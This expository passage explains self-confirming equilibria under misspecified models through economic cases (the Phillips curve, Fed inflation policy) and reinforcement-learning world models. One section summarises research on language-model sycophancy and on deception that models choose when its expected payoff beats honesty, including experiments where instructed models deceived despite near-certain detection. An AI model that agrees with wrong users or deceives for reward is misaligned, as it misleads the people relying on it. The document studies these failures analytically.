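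This method scores each model on data from its own policy, so a model can score well if it happens to be right about the actions that policy takes. Zhu and Han state, without proof, that the model and policy with the lowest misfit form an equilibrium. The seller is a counterexample. Under the model with a = 40 and b = 3.33, her two prices look equally good, so always charging the low price is optimal. This pair has a misfit of 0.22, compared with 0.52 for the true equilibrium. But if she always charges the low price, the line with b = 3 fits her data perfectly, so the pair violates the best-fit condition.

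Their numerical test couldn't expose the problem because one of its models fits best under every policy. The test had three states, two actions and four models, each a blend of the true model with between 5% and 45% random noise. The best-fitting model was the one with the least noise, and the method chose it in about 82% of rounds by the end of a 1,500-round run.

### When a wrong model earns more

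*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020, revised 2025) shows that whether a person with a wrong model does worse than people with the correct one depends on whether other people react to her. The paper compares the average payoffs of two groups with different models, assuming that the more successful model spreads.

Two firms sell the same product, and the price exceeds the cost per unit by 12 minus total output, on average. If both know this, each produces 4 and earns 16. Suppose instead that one firm is run by a newcomer who wrongly believes each extra unit lowers the price by only 0.5, and who estimates the rest of the demand curve from market prices. She settles on an output of 6 against a well-informed rival, who anticipates this and cuts back to 3. She earns 18, more than the 16 she would earn if both firms were well informed.

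Her model predicts the average price correctly at these outputs, so her data don't contradict it. She profits because her error commits her to a high output, and this works only if rivals can recognize her. He and Libgober find that no wrong model can outperform the correct one in a decision problem with no other players, so the driver and the heating controller gain nothing from their mistakes.

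People who learn within a wrong model can also do badly when they are rare and well when they are common. In one of He and Libgober's examples, two people each choose a low or high investment. In illustrative numbers, each gets 2 if both invest little and 2.5 if both invest a lot. If only one invests a lot, she gets 0.5 and the other gets 3. Well-informed people therefore always invest little. Misinformed people overestimate how much the two investments reinforce each other, and the size of their error depends on whom they meet. When they are rare, they invest a lot even with well-informed partners and average 0.5, while the well-informed average 2. When they are common, their data come mostly from pairs who both invest a lot, and their error is smaller. They then invest a lot only with each other and average 2.5, while the well-informed average 2.

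### Agents who doubt their own models

Players in a Berk-Nash equilibrium never suspect that all their models are wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (a master's thesis by Riccardo Formenti) studies players who suspect this. For each model that fits her feedback, such a player also considers how an action would perform if the truth differed somewhat from that model, giving less weight to larger differences.

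With this caution, unlike in the standard theory, a Nash equilibrium in which people mix between actions may not be self-confirming. Mixing requires the actions to be equally good, and worry about errors can break the tie if one action's payoff depends more heavily on what others do. Better feedback still reduces the number of self-confirming outcomes. Formenti finds that more caution doesn't always lead to more self-confirming outcomes, even though it gives players more reason to avoid the unfamiliar. It does if players observe their own payoffs and treat departures that their feedback can't distinguish in the same way.

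### Sycophancy as an equilibrium

Xu and colleagues use Berk-Nash equilibrium to explain *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In their theory, the system can agree or give an honest correction. Users approve of agreement with probability s and of honesty with probability h. The system assumes that these two probabilities add up to 1. Its models therefore have a single parameter θ, the approval rate for agreement, and always predict 1 − θ for honesty. If it agrees a share w of the time, the best fit is

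θ = ws + (1 − w)(1 − h).

It prefers agreement if θ is above 0.5 and honesty if θ is below 0.5. There are four main cases:

| Approval of agreement (s) | Approval of honesty (h) | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Always agrees |
| Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Always honest |
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Either can become permanent |
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Neither can; behavior alternates |

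A system with a correct model would be honest whenever h is greater than s. Xu and colleagues conclude that rewarding honesty more than agreement is not enough, and that approval of agreement must also fall below one half. They apply the same mathematics to hallucination, with fluent falsehoods in place of agreement. They report that no equilibrium exists in the last case, but that is true only if the system must always take the same action. For example, when s = 0.2 and h = 0.4, agreeing a quarter of the time is an equilibrium because it makes θ exactly 0.5.

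The third case contains two kinds of trap. Let s = 0.6 and h = 0.8. In one, a system that always agrees learns that θ = 0.6, which is correct for agreement, but wrongly infers that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time. Its model fits all its data, so this is an ordinary self-confirming equilibrium. This trap can occur without a misspecified model class, since a system that estimated the two rates separately could get stuck as the driver did.

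Having the wrong model class matters once the system experiments. Suppose it answers honestly 10% of the time. A system that estimated approval separately for honesty and agreement would soon learn that honest answers get 80% approval. With one parameter, the best fit is θ = 0.56, so the model still predicts 44% approval for honesty, and the system still favors agreement. It would have to be honest more than a quarter of the time for that to change. But the data now contradict the model, and anyone who compared predicted and actual approval for honest answers would see it.

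A second theorem covers a system that chooses between honesty and deception. The reward is 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 for getting caught, so deception is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. The system's estimate of that chance must stay within a fixed range. It always deceives if the whole range is below 45%, and never does if the whole range is above. If the range includes values on both sides and the true chance is above 45%, honesty is an equilibrium, but deception can keep recurring.

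The first of these results follows almost directly from the assumption. Suppose the system can't assign a risk above 10%, but the true risk is 80%. It expects an average payoff of 80 from deception and instead loses 60 on average. Ten attempts would typically produce eight failures, and even its most pessimistic model gives that outcome a probability of less than one in two million. The system keeps deceiving only because under the theory it can't reject the whole class of models.

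### What the language-model experiments test

Xu and colleagues ran two experiments on six language models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from GPT-4o mini to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The first varied the two approval rates over a 10-by-10 grid. At each point, a model chose between agreement and honesty 50 times, given its last 10 choices and their results. They repeated this with 10 random seeds. The models were almost always honest where the theory predicts honesty. Results varied widely between runs when both rates were high, and the models switched choices most often when both were low.

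This pattern is evidence that the learner doesn't always find the better response. It is weaker evidence for the one-parameter model, because a learner with a short memory could produce the same four regions. Suppose a learner estimates the two rates separately but forgets everything older than 10 steps, and assumes that any response it hasn't tried recently has an even chance of approval. If both rates are above 0.5, it tends to stay with whichever response it is using. If both are below 0.5, the other response keeps looking better, so it keeps switching.

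The second experiment used the deception payoffs with 11 risks of getting caught, again with 50 steps and 10 seeds. Xu and colleagues set each model's beliefs through its instructions. Models with overconfident instructions deceived nearly 100% of the time, even when they were almost certain to get caught. Those with pessimistic instructions almost never deceived, even when there was no risk. Models whose instructions allowed a risk between 10% and 60% deceived at intermediate rates, and less often as the true risk rose. The first two results show that instructions can outweigh ten visible outcomes, but not that the models were unable to represent the true risk, since the same models behaved differently under different instructions.

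The theory is meant to explain habits that form during training on human feedback, but neither experiment changed the models' weights. Training changes the network, so there is less reason to assume that its class of beliefs stays fixed. A large network could in principle represent separate approval rates for agreement and honesty. The experiments measured which response the models chose, but not what approval they expected for the other one. Asking the models to forecast both approval rates would be a more direct test, because under the assumed class the two forecasts always add up to 1.

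## How a learner can leave a self-confirming equilibrium: the Phillips curve example

Many learners give old data less weight than new data, in case the world has changed. This can end a self-confirming equilibrium even if the world hasn't changed and the learner never plans an experiment. The best-studied example, from monetary policy, is in Thomas Sargent's 1999 book *The Conquest of American Inflation*.

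A *Phillips curve* is a relation between inflation and unemployment. In the 1960s, economists noticed that high inflation tended to go with low unemployment, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation.

### A trade-off that the government can't use

In Sargent's model, surprise inflation lowers unemployment but expected inflation doesn't. Write π for inflation, U for unemployment and x for the government's inflation target, all in percent. With the book's numbers,

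π = x + e₂ and U = 5 − (π − x) + e₁,

where e₁ and e₂ are independent shocks with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. The public knows how the government sets policy, so it expects inflation of x, and only e₂ surprises it. Average unemployment is therefore 5 whatever the target is. The government wants to keep the average of U² + π² as low as possible. If it knew all this and could commit itself in advance, it would choose a target of 0.

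Instead, it believes that U = c + bπ plus noise, and it estimates c and b by least squares. Given those estimates, its best target is

x = −bc / (1 + b²).

Suppose the target is 5%. The data then cluster around 5% inflation and 5% unemployment, and each extra point of inflation comes with one point less unemployment. The fitted line is U = 10 − π, for which the best target is 10/2 = 5%, so the government has no reason to change its estimates or its policy.

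This line is also the true relation as long as the public expects inflation of 5, because 5 − (π − 5) = 10 − π. The government is right about everything it sees, but it wrongly thinks the line would stay in place if it changed the target. It predicts that zero inflation would bring unemployment of 10, when unemployment would stay at 5.

The result depends on which variable the government tries to predict. QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, one of a series of online economics lectures with working code, reproduces both of the book's cases:

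| Government's method | Believed relation | Average inflation | Unemployment it expects at zero inflation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Predicts unemployment from inflation | U = 10 − π | 5 | 10 |
| Predicts inflation from unemployment, then inverts the line | U = 25 − 2π | 10 | 25 |
| Knows the true model and commits | U = 5 on average | 0 | 5 |

In the second case, half the variation in unemployment comes from e₁, which is unrelated to inflation. The line that best predicts inflation from unemployment therefore has a slope of −0.5. The government inverts this line and concludes that a point of inflation lowers unemployment by two points. Its regression is correct as a forecast of inflation, but the inverted line does not fit the government's own data, in which an extra point of inflation still comes with only one point less unemployment.

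The first government's data contain no such contradiction. To discover its mistake, it would have to vary the target. If it did so at random with a standard deviation of 0.9, most of the variation in inflation would be expected and so would not affect unemployment. The estimated slope would be about −0.1 instead of −1, and the recommended target about 0.5. But a government that trusts its estimates sees no point in varying the target. Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, call this an experimentation trap.

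### Why ordinary least squares stays in the trap

Suppose the government re-estimates the line every period and uses certainty equivalence to set the target. Each update moves the estimates part of the way toward fitting the newest observation, and the size of this step is called the *gain*. Ordinary least squares weights all observations equally, so its gain in period t is about 1/t.

As the steps shrink, the shocks average out and the estimates follow a predictable path, which economists call the *mean dynamics*. Suppose the government has the right slope but thinks that c is 12. It sets a target of 6, and the new data lie around the line U = 11 − π. Once its estimate of c has fallen to 11, it sets a target of 5.5, and the new data lie around U = 10.5 − π. The intercept of the new line is always halfway between the current estimate and 10, so the estimate approaches 10 from either side.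 The estimated slope approaches −1 because the target affects average inflation but not how surprises affect unemployment.

The reverse regression is also stable, but its errors shrink only in proportion to t^−0.2, so reducing an error to a tenth of its size takes about 100,000 times as much data.

In a simulation in QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics*, a government that used ordinary least squares kept inflation close to 5 for all 1,000 periods. It started with beliefs as firm as if it had already seen 5,000 periods of equilibrium data. With weaker initial beliefs, even a government that uses ordinary least squares can move away from the equilibrium.

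### What happens when old data fade

A government that suspects the economy is changing may prefer a constant gain. With a gain of 0.025, an observation loses half its weight about every 27 periods. The estimates never settle completely, because a run of unusual new observations can always outweigh the old data.

One such run starts when the two shocks move together. If e₁ and e₂ are equal, they cancel in the formula for unemployment, so U stays at exactly 5 while inflation moves up and down. To the government, inflation seems to have no effect on unemployment. Cho and colleagues study a simplified version in which each shock is either +0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability. The shocks are then equal half the time, and the probability that they are equal ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000. With a gain of 0.025, those ten periods alone would move the estimated slope from −1 to about −0.78,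 and the government would lower its target from 5 to about 4.3.

After that, the government's own policy changes cause most of the movement in its estimate. The cut of 0.7 is more than twice the size of a typical shock. The public expects it, so unemployment stays around 5. The government now has data from two different levels of inflation with the same average unemployment, which moves the estimated slope closer to zero. It cuts inflation again, and the new data move the slope further. This stops only when the government believes inflation has no effect on unemployment and sets a target close to 0.

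If chance makes the slope look steeper, the government raises inflation. But the public expects that too, so unemployment again stays around 5, and the estimated slope moves back toward zero. So escapes lead to low inflation even when the first disturbance raises it.

The low inflation doesn't last either. Once the target stays near 0, the only remaining variation in inflation comes from surprises, which do affect unemployment. As the data from the disinflation lose weight in its estimates, the government rediscovers this short-run effect, mistakes it for a usable trade-off, and gradually returns to a target of 5. During the low-inflation years, its policy is nearly the best one, but it holds a false belief that its new data contradict.

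### The most likely unlikely route

Cho and colleagues analyze escapes with *large-deviation theory*, the mathematics of very improbable events. Many different sequences of shocks could carry the estimates out of a region around the equilibrium. As the gain shrinks, all of them become less probable, but at different rates. Eventually, nearly every escape follows the least improbable route. If g is the gain and T is the time of the first escape, then for bounded shocks

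g × log(average T) → S as g → 0,

so the average wait grows roughly like exp(S/g). The number S measures how hard the shocks have to push along the easiest route.

The driver who wrongly avoids route B shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose her times on route A are normally distributed with a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 10, and she updates her estimate with a constant gain. She would try B if a run of slow trips pushed her estimate for A above 45, so S is (15/10)² = 2.25. With a gain of 0.5, her estimate passes 45 about once in 240 trips. With a gain of 0.1, it does so about once in 40 billion trips. The formula gives 90 and 6 billion, so it predicts the huge difference between the two waits but not their exact lengths.

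For the Phillips curve, S is tiny. Cho and colleagues calculate a value of about 0.0005 for the simple model. The exponential doesn't have much effect unless the gain is smaller than that, which means a memory of thousands of periods. At ordinary gains, the formula is therefore almost no help in predicting how many periods an escape takes. It is more useful for predicting the route, and their simulated escapes stay close to the predicted one. *Escape dynamics* (Kolyuzhnov, Bogomolova and Slobodyan, 2014) uses a continuous-time approximation to derive the most probable escape point and the average wait, and tests it on the same policy problem.

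Leaving the equilibrium requires shocks mainly at the start. Very close to the equilibrium, the mean dynamics pull the estimates back. A little further out, they push the estimates toward zero inflation before eventually returning them to the equilibrium.

### How long the simulated escapes take

Cho and colleagues also simulate governments whose regressions include the previous two values of inflation and unemployment. In equilibrium these extra terms have coefficients of zero. During an escape, the government can use them to learn that the trade-off exists in the short run but disappears in the long run, which is closer to the truth. A patient government then chooses inflation close to 0. Here S is only about 0.00001, and escapes happen much sooner than in the simple model.

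In 1,000 simulated runs with a gain of 0.001, the time of first escape was roughly exponentially distributed. Many runs escaped early, but some took thousands of periods. Cho and colleagues report that they always observed an escape eventually, however small they made the gain.

With larger gains, escapes are common. In QuantEcon's simulation with a gain of 0.025, inflation started near 5, fell almost to 0 and stayed there for a long time, then rose slowly before falling again. It averaged 1.41 over 1,000 periods and was below 2 in 77% of them. No large shock caused any of the falls. QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation* likewise finds that escapes are frequent at the gains it uses. It also mentions a case in which inflation fell once and then stayed low, apparently indefinitely, and attributes the difference to the government's initial beliefs.

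### Does this explain American inflation?

US inflation rose from 3.3% in January 1973 to 8.4% a year later, and reached a second peak in April 1980. It then fell quickly under Paul Volcker, who had become chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979. The simulated escapes look similar. If they describe what happened, continuing to re-estimate a wrong theory was enough for the Fed to bring inflation down. The low inflation that followed would have been temporary.

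Early attempts to fit the model to the data failed. Heetaik Chung, in 1990, and Sargent, in his book, estimated versions in which the government should have cut inflation much earlier than the Fed did. Sargent, Williams and Zha had more success in *Shocks and Government Beliefs* (2004). They assumed that the Fed expected the coefficients of its Phillips curve to drift, and estimated how much drift it expected. A Fed that expects more drift gives more weight to recent data.

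Their model forecast inflation one month ahead with a typical error of 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.36 for the better of two standard statistical models. Four years ahead, the errors were 1.8 and 2.4 points. According to the estimates, the shocks of the early 1970s convinced the Fed that low inflation would require much higher unemployment, and the increase it thought necessary fell nearly to zero only in the early 1980s. If the Fed had kept its beliefs of January 1964, the country would have avoided much of the inflation of the 1970s. If it had kept its beliefs of December 1973, inflation would have stayed around 10%.

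These results support the idea that changing beliefs drove inflation, but they are evidence against the escape story. In the estimated model, surprise inflation has almost no effect on unemployment, so inflation in the self-confirming equilibrium is 2.24%, barely above the ideal of 2%. The high inflation of the 1970s was therefore a temporary departure from a low-inflation equilibrium, not an equilibrium from which the Fed escaped. Sargent and colleagues conclude that escape dynamics matter less than the short-term effect of shocks on beliefs.

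The researchers also had to infer these beliefs, by choosing the amount of expected drift that made the Fed's actual decisions look optimal. When they estimated the drift from unemployment data alone, they found much less of it, and the resulting model missed both inflation peaks of the 1970s. They argue that a large amount of drift is still plausible, because transcripts of Fed meetings show policymakers preoccupied with the latest data.

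The rise in unemployment during the disinflation is also hard to explain with their model. Unemployment passed 10% in 1982, but in the model a policy that the public expects can't raise unemployment, so the increase has to come from other shocks. Many economists instead think that tight monetary policy caused much of it.

Other models of a learning Fed explain the same history with different mistakes. In Giorgio Primiceri's model, the Fed misjudged the natural rate of unemployment. In one by Timothy Cogley and Sargent, the Fed hesitated to cut inflation because a model it had almost rejected predicted that doing so would be disastrous. A good fit to inflation alone doesn't show which mistake the Fed made.

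### The inflation of the 2020s

Inflation surged again in 2021 and reached 9.1% by June 2022. The Fed kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, as Menon recounts. Romer and Romer (2026) treat the continued loose policy of 2021 and the rapid tightening of 2022 and 2023 as separate episodes.

In 2025, Sargent and Noah Williams tried to explain the delay. QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* sets out their argument and reproduces much of it with public data. By 2020, the Fed had come to believe from past data that inflation fades quickly and responds only weakly to the state of the economy. It also overestimated how much unused capacity the economy had. All three beliefs were reasons to wait. In QuantEcon's version, a Fed with its beliefs from 2000 would have raised its rate well above 4% before the actual Fed started raising its own.

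The simulated Fed's recommended rate has a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate from 1991 to 2025. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each quarter's calculation starts from the previous quarter's actual rate and penalizes large changes. The recommended rate would therefore track the actual rate fairly well even if the simulated Fed's beliefs were poor. The simulation also stops all learning in 2020 and 2021 to keep the extreme pandemic data from distorting the estimates, so some of the delay results from that choice.

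Sargent and Williams suggest that the Fed's earlier success produced its mistaken beliefs. If a central bank responds strongly whenever inflation rises, inflation soon falls again, and the data show low persistence. In QuantEcon's example, measured persistence falls from nearly 1 to about 0.5 as the response becomes stronger. Real data provide some evidence of such a change. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) reports that Cogley, Primiceri and Sargent found that deviations of inflation from its trend became more persistent during the high inflation of the 1970s and less persistent after Volcker. The Kansas City Fed concludes that policymakers should treat low persistence as a result of their policy and not rely on it when choosing a weaker response.

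QuantEcon calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, but only the match between beliefs and data clearly holds. The Fed's beliefs were right about inflation under a strong response, but a weaker response was optimal given those beliefs. The Fed was also too optimistic about the weaker response, and this kind of error leads to its own correction because the learner tries the alternative and sees the result. The Fed tried waiting, inflation persisted, and the estimated persistence jumped back toward 1 when the simulated Fed resumed learning in 2022.

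The delay has other possible explanations. In 2020 the Fed announced that it would respond to average inflation over time, and Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025) estimate that it then did so, reacting strongly to average inflation and not to current inflation. In their model, such a rule delays the response to large demand shocks even if the central bank's beliefs about the economy are correct. QuantEcon also mentions accounts that attribute the loose policy to government finances.

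### When forgetting helps other learners

Whatever happened at the Fed, a learner that discounts old data can leave a self-confirming equilibrium without deciding to explore, if noise in its ordinary data can change its estimates enough to change its actions. For example, slow trips on A can change the driver's estimates enough that the driver takes another route.

The gambler who gave up on the better slot machine can't escape this way. The steady machine pays exactly 50 cents every time, so her new data contain no noise that could lead her to try the better one again. Discounting old data doesn't help the controller of the backwards heater either. Its new data fit both models equally well, so discounting shrinks the wrong model's lead but never reverses it.

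Whether a learner stays out of the equilibrium depends on what it learns after leaving. The driver stays out because she discovers that B really is faster, and her new trips keep confirming it. The government adopts another false belief, and its new data lead it back to the old one.

The timing of an escape is hard to predict even for someone who knows the model. When waiting times are exponential, the chance of an escape in the next period doesn't depend on how long the equilibrium has lasted. After 5,000 periods without one, an escape in the next 100 is as likely as it was at the beginning.

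## Learned world models in reinforcement learning

The government in the Phillips curve example estimated two numbers, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent's world model may be a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. Such a network can represent almost any rule about what follows from an action, but the agent can still end up with a false model that fits its data, because its policy determines which data it gets.

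Learning a model and practicing inside it goes back at least to Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1991. In *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace this approach from Dyna to PlaNet, which learns to predict from images and plans with its predictions, and to Dreamer, which improves its policy on imagined sequences of events.

### Training on the agent's own trajectories

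DreamerV3, a 2023 version of Dreamer, repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happens in a *replay buffer*.
2. The program trains the world model on random batches from the buffer. The model compresses each observation into a list of numbers. From that list and an action, it predicts the next list, the reward and whether the episode ends.
3. The model generates imagined sequences, and the program adjusts the policy to earn more reward in them.

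The policy learns only in the third step, so any mistake in the model can become a mistake in the policy.

The training loss is an average over the buffer:

loss(M) = Σ f(s, a) × error of M at (s, a),

where f(s, a) is the share of the buffer that comes from taking action a in state s. As in the misfit formula for Berk-Nash equilibrium, a state-action pair that never occurs has a weight of zero. Rare pairs hardly matter either. Suppose a model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where the true reward is −1. If one step in 10,000 falls there, this huge error adds only 0.0021 to the average.

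The buffer also keeps data from earlier policies, so it usually covers more than the current policy visits. Unlike a table, a network makes predictions for states it has no data on. Training on new data from visited states changes those predictions too, so it can correct an off-path error by luck or create a new one.

### Two errors in a small maze

In this maze, an agent has to get from S to G in as few moves as possible:

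```
S . A . G
. . B . .
. . C . .
```

The middle column is a wall with three doors, A, B and C. The agent can go through a door only sideways, and it can't tell whether a door is locked without pushing it. The trip takes 4 moves through A, 6 through B and 8 through C. A is locked and the other two are open, so the best route is through B. The agent's model is right about C but wrongly predicts that A is open and B is locked.

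In the first episode, the agent heads for A, pushes, and stays where it is. The planner chose A because the model wrongly predicted a high reward, an example of *model exploitation*. The single failed push corrects this error, and the agent then goes round through C and arrives after 9 moves.

From then on the agent goes through C in 8 moves. Its model predicts every move correctly, so its loss on these trips is zero. It may walk past B each time, but it never pushes, because the model predicts that a push would waste a move. In this self-confirming failure, the agent takes 2 extra moves per episode for as long as it follows its model.

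If the agent couldn't update its model, it would keep pushing on A forever, and both errors would last. When it learns from the results of its actions, only the error about B remains. A network might even acquire the error about B by correcting the one about A, since after finding A locked, it could predict that similar doors are locked too.

A planner is likely to exploit a model's errors even if they are unbiased. Suppose it compares plans that are all actually worth 0, and its estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans will seem worth 1.5, and the best-looking of 1,000 will seem worth 3.2. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that a policy that exploits model errors may fail catastrophically. Similarly, Wang and colleagues say that learned simulators may be useful for ranking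 policies but unsafe for optimizing them.

Random actions can end the self-confirming failure if one action is enough to test the belief. If the agent passes B once per episode and makes 4% of its moves in a random direction, it pushes on B about once in 100 episodes. But if the door were at the end of a side corridor and testing it took five unplanned moves in a row, the chance of making all five on a given pass would be about 1 in 10 billion.

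### Learning from another agent's data

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested what happens when an agent can't correct its model by acting. They used DreamerV3 on 31 simulated tasks, including walking robots, robot arms and simple video games, and compared three agents:

- The Active agent collected its own data over a million steps.
- The Passive agent trained on the Active agent's complete buffer from the start and added nothing to it.
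- The Tandem agent trained on exactly the same batches as the Active agent, in the same order, but started with different random weights.

The agents that collected no data generally did worse, especially the Tandem agents. In a maze where a ball had to roll to a goal, only the Active agent succeeded. The places along its path had a median of 650 earlier visits in the training data, compared with 54.5 for the Passive agent and 37 for the Tandem agent. The policies of these two agents had led them into places the data barely covered, where the model's predictions were poor. In one case the Passive agent's model reconstructed an image showing the ball near the goal when it was still far away.

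These agents also predicted high rewards on trajectories that earned little, as expected when an agent exploits errors in its model and nothing corrects them. On some tasks, however, the Passive agent learned faster than the Active one because it had good examples from the beginning.

Chen and colleagues measured each agent's model loss on its own test runs. The Active agent's loss was low because it had repeatedly collected data where its policy went, so the low loss doesn't show that its model was accurate everywhere. When the researchers gave Tandem agents the Active agent's model at every training step, the performance gap nearly disappeared on some tasks but remained large on others. A model that works well for the policy that gathered its data can still make wrong predictions for another policy.

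Passive agents recovered the Active agent's performance when about 10% of their data came from their own policy. In an adaptive version, an agent collected new data only when its model loss on test runs exceeded 1.35 times its loss on the buffer. On average, only 5.67% of its data then had to come from its own policy. Training on exploratory data also improved performance, while training only on the later, more expert half of the buffer lowered it.

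The experiment therefore tests the value of feedback, but not the self-confirming failure. Testing that failure would require showing that the Active agent missed a better policy because its model undervalued that policy. The maps of visited places show that an Active agent trained only for the task kept to certain routes, but the researchers didn't measure what its model predicted about the other routes. The adaptive version wouldn't help the agent that avoids door B either, because that agent has almost no loss on its own trips and would never trigger new data collection.

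### Habits that work only on familiar paths

An agent can also learn a false rule that doesn't hurt its performance until something pushes it off its usual path. In an example from *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023), an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must reach the goal of the same color. At first it has to remember the signal. Once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it can infer the signal from its location and no longer needs to remember it.

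The agents learned with PPO, a common method that improves a policy directly, without a world model. When ice added after training made them slip from one path to the other, their performance dropped because they could no longer choose the right goal. The new positions were all possible in the original maze, but the trained policy didn't reach them.

Suau and colleagues call this a failure of *out-of-trajectory* generalization, in which the agent is wrong about another path through the same environment. A follow-up, *Breaking Habits* (2025), distinguishes it from the broader problem of adapting to an environment with different rewards, observations or dynamics.

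Their theory explains why training favors such habits. They call a summary of the state adequate for a policy if it predicts rewards and next states everywhere that policy goes. They prove that such a summary never needs more variables than one that predicts them everywhere, and sometimes needs fewer. A network that learns to ignore unnecessary inputs may therefore drop information that is redundant only because of the current policy.

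Likewise, a world model that predicts reward from location alone would match all the data from the maze without ice. The policy based on it is the best one for that maze, so this is a self-confirming equilibrium in which the model's error does not immediately reduce the reward.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

If a model is reliable only near the data, one remedy is to keep each new policy close to the one that gathered them. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, work out how close it has to be. Let r be the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action in any state, and let γ be the discount factor. They prove that

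|real return − return predicted by the model| ≤ N × (L_R/γ + K × L_P) / (1/r − γ).

Here N is the average episode length under the old policy. L_R and L_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states on the old policy's data, and K measures how sharply predicted values can change between similar states. A second theorem guarantees that the real improvement is at least the predicted improvement minus a similar error term.

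The theorems assume that episodes end, that γ is above 1/2, and that the model's predictions change smoothly enough between similar states. The new policy must also give positive probability to exactly the same actions as the old one. Finally, r must be below 1/γ, so when γ is 0.99, an update can raise an action's probability by at most about 1%.

The guarantee can be weak in practice. For episodes of 100 steps, with r = 1.005, an average reward error of 0.001 and no error about next states, the error term in the second theorem is about 30. An episode with a reward of 1 at every step would have a discounted return of only 63, so the predicted improvement from a small policy change would rarely be large enough for the guarantee to apply.

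The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, adds the model's errors to PPO's objective. PPO removes the incentive to change the policy beyond a threshold, commonly 10% or 20%, but doesn't strictly forbid larger changes. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored higher overall than both PPO and a version of PPO that added the same model losses without limiting their effect. Its model also predicted transitions more accurately, though only on data from its current policy. A version that trained its policy entirely on imagined sequences learned in several games, but its median score was lower than those of the other methods.

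These limits protect against model exploitation. In the maze with three doors, they would prevent a sudden switch to A. They wouldn't help the agent discover B, because an action with zero probability must stay at zero. Delgrange and colleagues prove that their updates lead to the best policy in finite environments, but only if the first policy gives every action a positive chance and the training data cover every state. Even then, if each update raised the probability of pushing on B by 1% of its current value, going from 1% to 50% would take nearly 400 updates.

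Another experiment in the paper comes much closer to the self-confirming failure. An agent enters one of two corridors, usually the top one. At the end of either corridor, moving right gives a reward of 1. Moving up gives a reward of about 5 in the top corridor but a large penalty in the bottom one. For example, if the agent enters the bottom corridor 10% of the time, the penalty is about 95, so the average reward for moving up is −5.

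PPO learned a representation that merged the two final squares. An agent that can't tell them apart does best by moving right, which gives a reward of 1 from either square, so nothing in the resulting data trains it to separate them. PPO reached a return of about 4.8, while DeepSPI learned to tell the squares apart and reached about 8. DeepSPI is also trained to predict rewards, and moving up gives 5 from one square and −95 from the other. It can't predict both from a merged representation, so even occasional moves up train it to separate the squares.

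### Adding states beyond the path

A different approach is to train on states that the policy wouldn't reach. *Equilibrium World Models* (Schaab and Scheidegger, 2026) does this to compute how people should behave in economic models whose rules are known exactly. Standard neural methods simulate the economy under the current policy and adjust the network until the equilibrium conditions hold at the simulated states. Schaab and Scheidegger impose the same conditions on a wider set of states, which they create by forcing disasters or changing the capital stock and then applying the rules.

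In their first test, disasters cut output by 45% and are under way in about 0.5% of periods. They ran each method from ten random starts and measured how far its policy violated the equilibrium conditions at new states:

| States used for training | Median error in normal times | Median error in disasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| The policy's own simulated path | 0.00033 | 0.0053 |
| Wider set, exact expectations | 0.00025 | 0.00073 |
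| Wider set, expectations approximated by a network | 0.00039 | 0.0016 |

The errors in normal times are all small, so they don't reveal the much larger error that the standard method makes in disasters. The approximation in the last row is somewhat less accurate than the version above it but needs a sixth as many exact calculations during policy training.

With no added coverage, the method reduces to the standard one. Schaab and Scheidegger show that the solution in that case is a self-confirming equilibrium, provided that the training states are those the final policy generates and that the equilibrium conditions hold exactly at those states. As coverage grows and all other errors shrink to zero, any policy the method converges to is correct throughout the covered region. They don't prove that training a network achieves this.

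They also bound the error on any set of test states. The bound is proportional to B, the largest ratio of a state's frequency in the test to its frequency in training. Disasters make up 0.5% of the simulated path and 34% of the wider set. For a test made up only of disasters, B is therefore at least 200 after training on the simulated path, and could be as low as 3 after training on the wider set. If a test state never occurs in training, B is infinite and there is no bound.

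The difference was greater in a model of several trading economies. With either two or four countries, the standard method failed to reach an acceptable solution from any of ten random starts. Nearly tripling the training time for two countries didn't fix this. The full new method succeeded from nine starts with two countries and from all ten with four. The standard method's solutions also underpriced insurance against disasters.

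Disasters do occur on the simulated path, though, so they are rare rather than off-path. The standard method may struggle partly because it has too little data on them. The remedy also requires knowing the economy's rules, which let Schaab and Scheidegger work out what happens in states the policy avoids. An agent that has to learn the rules can imagine pushing on door B, but its model will predict that the door is locked.

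### How much direct evidence exists

Few experiments demonstrate the self-confirming failure directly in a neural world model. To do so, researchers would need to know that a better policy exists, show that the agent's model undervalues it, and show that the agent keeps avoiding it while its own data fit the model. The experiment with the two corridors comes close, but it used PPO, which has no world model. Dai and colleagues simulated a learner that became certain of one of two wrong models, but each model consisted of two numbers.

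*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) examines MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model. The study used models from different stages of training to evaluate policies from other stages. The models were more accurate for action sequences that the current policy was likely to choose. According to the paper, this could limit improvement, because a model may misjudge a better policy that the agent hasn't adopted yet.

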